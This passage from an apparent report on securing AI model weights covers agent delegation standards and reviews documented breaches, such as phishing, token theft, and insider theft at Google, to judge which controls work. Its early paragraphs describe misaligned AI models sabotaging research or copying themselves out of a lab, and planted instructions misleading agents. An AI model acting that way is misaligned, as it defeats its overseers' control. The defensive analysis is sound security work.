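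Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, cites an incident in which OpenAI accidentally intruded into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Schuett argues that traditional security controls aren't enough for autonomous software, because agents can operate with legitimate credentials and improvise. A stronger login wouldn't help against an agent that already has authorized access, so the lab has to limit what that access covers and monitor how the agent uses it.

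The SL5 draft also treats AI models as possible insiders. Thiergart and colleagues write that misaligned or compromised models may try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab, and call this "a distinct form of insider threat". Their first version contains no measures specifically against it, although they expect the defenses against states to help substantially. This gap is notable because one of the main uses they have in mind for SL5 is in a lab that has almost fully automated its AI research, where agents could easily outnumber the staff.

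In the draft, experiments that AI models conduct run in confined environments outside the enclaves that hold the weights. At the example lab, an agent could write an evaluation and propose a manifest, but a researcher would have to sign the manifest before the code could run on the weights.

An agent shouldn't count as one of the two people in dual authorisation. Two copies of the same model are likely to share weaknesses, so a text that misleads one may well mislead the other.

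### Standards for delegating authority

Most of the standards work concerns agents that act for a particular user. Kasselman and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0, which lets users give one app access to their data in another. At the example lab, the researcher would log in to an authorisation server, preferably with a passkey, and approve a specific kind of access. The agent would then prove its identity with its workload credential and receive an access token that names both the agent and the researcher. The weights service can give this token fewer rights than the researcher has, and the log records which agent acted for which researcher.

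Under the draft's design, the program surrounding the language model holds the credentials and makes the requests. The model never receives a token, so a planted instruction can't make it reveal one. The model can still generate a harmful request, and the program will send it with a valid token. If a tool passes the request on to other services, the draft recommends exchanging the token for one valid only for that transaction, so that a thief can't use it for anything else.

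For sensitive actions, the authorisation server can require the user's confirmation. Under the draft, the server has to record the approval itself, for example through a notification on the user's phone, so a click in the agent's own window isn't enough. Kasselman and colleagues note that the protocol they suggest doesn't work well when an agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task. For model weights, a passkey signature on the exact request would be stronger evidence of approval than a tap on a phone.

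A harder problem is turning the agent's task into a list of permissions, which has to happen before any of these steps. People usually give the task in ordinary language, such as "find out why the model fails on these questions", and the draft doesn't specify how to do this conversion. If the agent writes the list, it is proposing its own access, and the researcher has to judge whether each permission is necessary.

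Delegation gets harder when agents start other agents. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing systems were meant for a single trust domain and a few steps of delegation, and can't adequately express or limit authority that agents keep passing on. A lab can avoid part of this problem by keeping its agents in one trust domain, and more of it by forbidding them to pass on access to the weights.

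None of this is a finished standard. A working group has adopted the IETF draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* and replaced it with a successor, according to the draft's page. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another IETF draft, reports that the OAuth working group added agents acting for users to its remit in June 2026, and that several dozen individual proposals now cover parts of the problem. It also notes that no standard yet defines a portable record of which agent used whose credential, for what and when.

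On 28 April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the organisation behind passkeys, announced a working group on AI agents with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. It acknowledged that today's login systems "were designed for direct human interaction". *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes a system in which agents sign in for users without holding their raw credentials, and users can review and revoke the access. The group also wants a clear boundary between actions started by a user and those started by an agent. That boundary would be the most useful part for a service that controls access to model weights, because the service could then reserve some actions for people.

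Much of the FIDO Alliance's work on AI agents concerns shopping and payments, and even that work is at an early stage. Andrew Shikiar, its chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the question of who or what is behind an agent's transaction, and how to confirm it, remains unresolved. A lab has an easier task than an online shop because it runs both the agents and the weights service. It can already give each agent its own identity and refuse any request for weights from an agent without a manifest signed by a person.

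## Which controls would have stopped the breaches on record

The four views on protecting model weights rest on different guesses about the attacker. Companies and courts have described some breaches in enough detail to test these guesses. Most happened outside AI labs, and the thieves usually wanted customer records. Staff have to read these records to do their jobs, and a whole database may fit on a phone. Weights are far larger and nobody needs to read them, so a control that failed elsewhere might still work for a lab.

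### Fake login pages

In early 2017, Google began requiring its staff to use physical security keys instead of one-time codes. In July 2018 it told the security journalist Brian Krebs that it had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" among its more than 85,000 employees since the change. The keys used U2F, a forerunner of FIDO2 that already tied each signature to a website's address. The claim is Google's own, and some phishers may have moved on to easier targets.

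A better comparison comes from a 2022 phishing campaign that targeted two companies with different login methods. On 20 July, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received text messages within about a minute. The messages linked to cloudflare-okta.com, a domain registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page copied Cloudflare's login screen, sent each password to the attackers and then asked for a one-time code. Three employees entered their passwords. The attackers tried them but could not log in, because Cloudflare's real login required a security key.

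Twilio, which sells messaging services to other companies, received similar texts but lacked this protection. The attackers got into its internal systems and reached data belonging to 209 customers, as well as 93 accounts on Authy, Twilio's app for two-factor login. Twilio then gave all its employees FIDO2 keys. The security firm Group-IB traced the campaign across more than 130 organisations.

Employees at both companies fell for the messages, and only the type of login kept the attackers out of Cloudflare. This comparison is about as close to a controlled experiment as real attacks get. Even a small lab can't rely on careful staff. Three out of 76 is about 4%. If each of 50 researchers had a 4% chance of falling for such a message, the chance that at least one did would be about 87%. With only ten researchers, it would still be about a third.

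Cloudflare also found that the fake page was built to install AnyDesk, a remote-control program, on the victim's computer. None of its employees got that far. If one had, the attackers could have waited for the employee to touch the key instead of trying to get a password.

Phishing was still getting past one-time codes three years later, in September 2025. Josh Junon, who maintained several popular packages on npm, the main library of shared JavaScript code, received an email telling him to renew his two-factor login. It linked to npmjs.help instead of npmjs.com. He entered his password and a one-time code, which the attackers used on the real site. They then published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. These versions redirected cryptocurrency payments and stayed up for about two hours.

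A passkey registered at npmjs.com would not have worked at npmjs.help. GitHub, which runs npm, announced later that month that it would phase out one-time codes in favour of FIDO. Requiring a second maintainer to approve each release would probably have stopped the attack too. The weak login was the package maintainer's, so an AI lab that gives every researcher a security key is still exposed if it installs a package whose author doesn't have one.

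In August 2025, Google also disclosed a breach, in which criminals copied data about small and medium-sized businesses from one of its databases at Salesforce, a company that hosts customer records. The group responsible was phoning employees at many companies, posing as IT support, and persuading them to connect a data-export program by entering a code on Salesforce's genuine page. Google didn't describe the call to its employee, but if it followed the usual pattern, there was no fake login page, and the employee approved the attackers' program much as in a device-code attack. Blocking every program that an administrator hadn't approved would have prevented this, whether or not the employee used a passkey.

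### Stolen sessions and tokens

CircleCI runs automated software builds for other companies, so it stores many of their passwords and access keys. According to its January 2023 incident report, malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022, and the antivirus software missed it. The malware stole the cookie from a session the engineer had opened with two-factor login. The attackers used the cookie from another location, and on 22 December they copied customers' secrets from a production system. CircleCI learned of the problem a week later, when a customer reported suspicious activity.

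A hardware passkey wouldn't have stopped the CircleCI breach, because the attackers copied a session cookie from an engineer's genuine login. Binding the session to the engineer's laptop would have made the cookie useless elsewhere and forced the attackers to work through the laptop. The engineer's regular duties included creating access tokens for production systems, so requiring a second person to approve each token would have been another obstacle. CircleCI later cut the number of people with production access and added another login check.

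The data stolen from CircleCI was encrypted, but the attackers took the encryption keys from a running program. A lab that encrypts its weights on disk and decrypts them in ordinary memory would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, which confidential computing is meant to prevent.

A larger token theft in August 2025 involved no employee's session. Salesloft's chat tool, Drift, connected to its customers' Salesforce databases with access tokens. Attackers stole these tokens from Drift's cloud systems and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies, including Cloudflare, whose security keys had stopped a phishing attack in 2022. The attackers copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases, in which Cloudflare found 104 access tokens for its own services.

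Okta, which sells login systems, was also a Drift customer. It reported that the attackers tried a stolen token against its Salesforce data and failed, because Okta accepted such connections only from approved network addresses. Here, too, one defense stopped a campaign that had got past another, which is good evidence for rules like Anthropic's on approved network locations. Requiring staff to log in with passkeys couldn't have helped, because the tokens belonged to a program. A lab should count every outside tool with a standing token as another way in, and give none of them access to the weights.

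### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider theft at a frontier AI developer was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists Google's protections at the time. Google required two-factor login from every employee and identified each device before letting it join the network. It restricted the relevant documents to staff whose work involved them, and it logged uploads to outside services such as Dropbox. Ding had permission to access the documents, so the login did not stop him even though it worked as intended.

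According to the indictment, he copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors alleged in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* that this got past Google's data loss prevention system, software that monitors for confidential files leaving the network. The uploads totaled more than 1,000 files from May 2022 to May 2023, about three a day.

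Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them as evidence of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but didn't mention the earlier files. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which had been in the logs for 19 months.

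Google also had an alert for employees who seemed to be in two places at once, for instance by logging in from one country and scanning a badge in another. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days to make it look as if he was at work. Google learned this from camera footage on the day it locked the laptop. The colleague said Ding had asked him to do it. If coworkers are this willing to help each other around a rule, a second person's approval could become a formality.

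In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The evidence covered more than 2,000 pages about Google's chips and the software that links thousands of them. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but kept the trade secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

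Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has sanctioned his business network. His lawyers argued that he had copied personal notes to help remember his work. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China.

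If the judge is right that the theft was feeble, Google has more reason to worry, because an amateurish method worked for a year. Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal cloud accounts might have stopped it, although Ding might have photographed his screen instead. Requiring a second person's approval would have done little, because engineers open design documents all day and nobody could review every access.

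An enclave wouldn't have protected these documents either, because engineers have to read them. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second would also have done little, since documents are so much smaller than weights. At about 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of text come to 6 megabytes, which would take one minute to transfer at that rate. A one-terabyte model would take 116 days. Ding copied and pasted a little at a time, which works for documents but would have been impractical for weights.

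Trusted engineers outside AI have also copied files in bulk. According to the US Department of Justice, an engineer at a Southern California company who had access to technology for detecting missile launches transferred more than 3,600 files. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and received 46 months in prison.

### The recording device at OpenAI

The newest insider case at an AI developer is still an allegation. According to the criminal complaint, on 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder in a conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives most of the public details. Cameras had recorded an OpenAI engineer about six times in September near the room, which he had no authority to use. OpenAI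 then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the engineer is charged with using or "endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications, not with stealing weights. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

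Prosecutors have since alleged that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought his wife and son's plane tickets to Saudi Arabia, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that by early December prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke his $1 million bond. His lawyer says that he has complied with the conditions of his release and won't flee. No court has ruled on the charge.

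The four approaches protect files, so none of them would stop a microphone from recording what people say. RAND treats this as a separate problem. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways of stealing the know-how behind AI models and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that few people or places hold a complete insight. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports similar calls from researchers for tighter limits on what employees can reach.

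The allegation still matters for weight security, because a person who can hide a recorder in a meeting room might also be able to attach a tampered cable to a colleague's workstation. Recordings could reveal who has access to the weights and who is unhappy at work, which would help an attacker choose whom to bribe. Rooms where people use or approve access to the weights therefore need the same physical checks as the machines.

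### Bribed staff at Coinbase and Twitter

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed customer-support workers outside the United States to copy customer records. The workers used their own accounts, so no login check could have flagged them. The records covered 69,461 people and included names, addresses and images of identity documents. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet, which Coinbase refused to pay.

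The bribed support workers had no access to passwords or the private keys that control customers' money, so the criminals had to use the records to trick customers into sending money themselves. Among these cases, this is the best evidence for keeping people away from the most valuable data, though it comes from a company with an interest in stressing what it didn't lose.

Press reports described one worker at a contractor in India photographing her screen with her own phone. Limits on network traffic would not stop that, but photographing a screen is a slow way to steal weights. If a screen shows 10,000 hexadecimal digits, each photograph captures 5,000 bytes. Copying a one-terabyte model would take 200 million photographs, or more than six years at one per second.

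In an older case at Twitter, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, two employees gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. One of them, Abouammo, had also received payments from a Saudi official, and prosecutors charged him with giving the FBI false documents about the payments. A jury convicted him in August 2022. The US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) shows that his appeal had reached the Court by January 2026. The other employee, Ali Alzabarah, left the country and hasn't stood trial, so the accusations against him remain unproven.

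Coinbase and Twitter could have required a second person's approval before anyone viewed an unusual number of accounts, or an account unrelated to a customer's request. This would have limited the damage at Coinbase but helped less at Twitter, where even a few dissidents' details were valuable and two employees were allegedly involved. The rule suits model weights better than customer records. Labs rarely have a good reason to copy weights, so an approver can take time over each request.

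### Weights that got out by other routes

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of weights that a frontier lab had kept private. The best-known weight leaks began with copies that developers had given to outsiders. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted a download link on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online under another name. Mistral's chief executive said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. These may be the one or two escapes that RAND counted.

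Better logins at Meta or Mistral wouldn't have prevented either leak, because the recipients already had the files. Confidential computing would let a developer run its model on a customer's machines without handing over readable weights. Mistral had put a watermark in the leaked copy, which can help identify the source but can't undo the leak.

A rival can also copy much of a model's behavior without having its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six AI companies based in China distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Even a perfect enclave would let these answers out, because the service exists to provide them. Developers have to look for suspicious accounts and patterns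 of questions instead.

### How far the cases can settle the argument

A simple count of cases would be misleading. Insiders are over-represented in court papers because investigators know their names and can often arrest them, whereas foreign hackers rarely stand trial in the United States. Companies tend to publish detailed reports when a breach involves customers' data and they have to explain themselves, but stolen weights may affect no customer directly. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 that a hacker had got into an internal discussion forum, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from *The New York Times*. Failed attacks usually leave no public record, and Cloudflare's report on one is an exception.

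The evidence is strongest for security keys and network restrictions, because in both cases the same attackers faced different defenses. Security keys stopped attackers who used fake login pages in 2022, and Okta's network rule blocked the use of a stolen token in 2025. No comparable test exists for a second person's approval or for an enclave, so the argument for them depends more on reasoning about how the thefts worked.

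Even so, the cases suggest that a lab should deal with fake login pages first, because they are common and cheap to stop. After that, the attackers most worth worrying about are those who start with a valid session or a legitimate job. Ding needed no technical skill to get past Google's login because he worked there, and the criminals who targeted Coinbase bribed insiders.

The table gives a judgement on whether each control, applied to the data in question, would have changed the result.

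| Case | Hardware passkey | Secured workstation and session | Second person's approval | No direct access to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twilio, 2022 | Yes, as at Cloudflare | Probably, if only company laptops could log in | For bulk access only | Partly, since staff need some records |
| npm, 2025 | Yes | Little | Yes, for each release | Not relevant, since the attackers added code |
| Google's Salesforce data, 2025 | Probably not | Yes, by blocking unapproved programs | Probably, for new programs | Partly |
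| CircleCI, 2022 | No | Yes against the copied cookie, less against malware on the laptop | Probably, for production access | Partly, by protecting the encryption keys |
| Drift, 2025 | No | Yes, as at Okta | No | Partly, by giving Drift less access |
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | No | Partly, by blocking personal cloud accounts | Little | No for documents, yes for weights |
| OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | No | No | No | No, since the target was speech |
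| Coinbase, 2025, and Twitter | No | Little | Partly, for unusual requests | Partly, and it protected Coinbase's keys |
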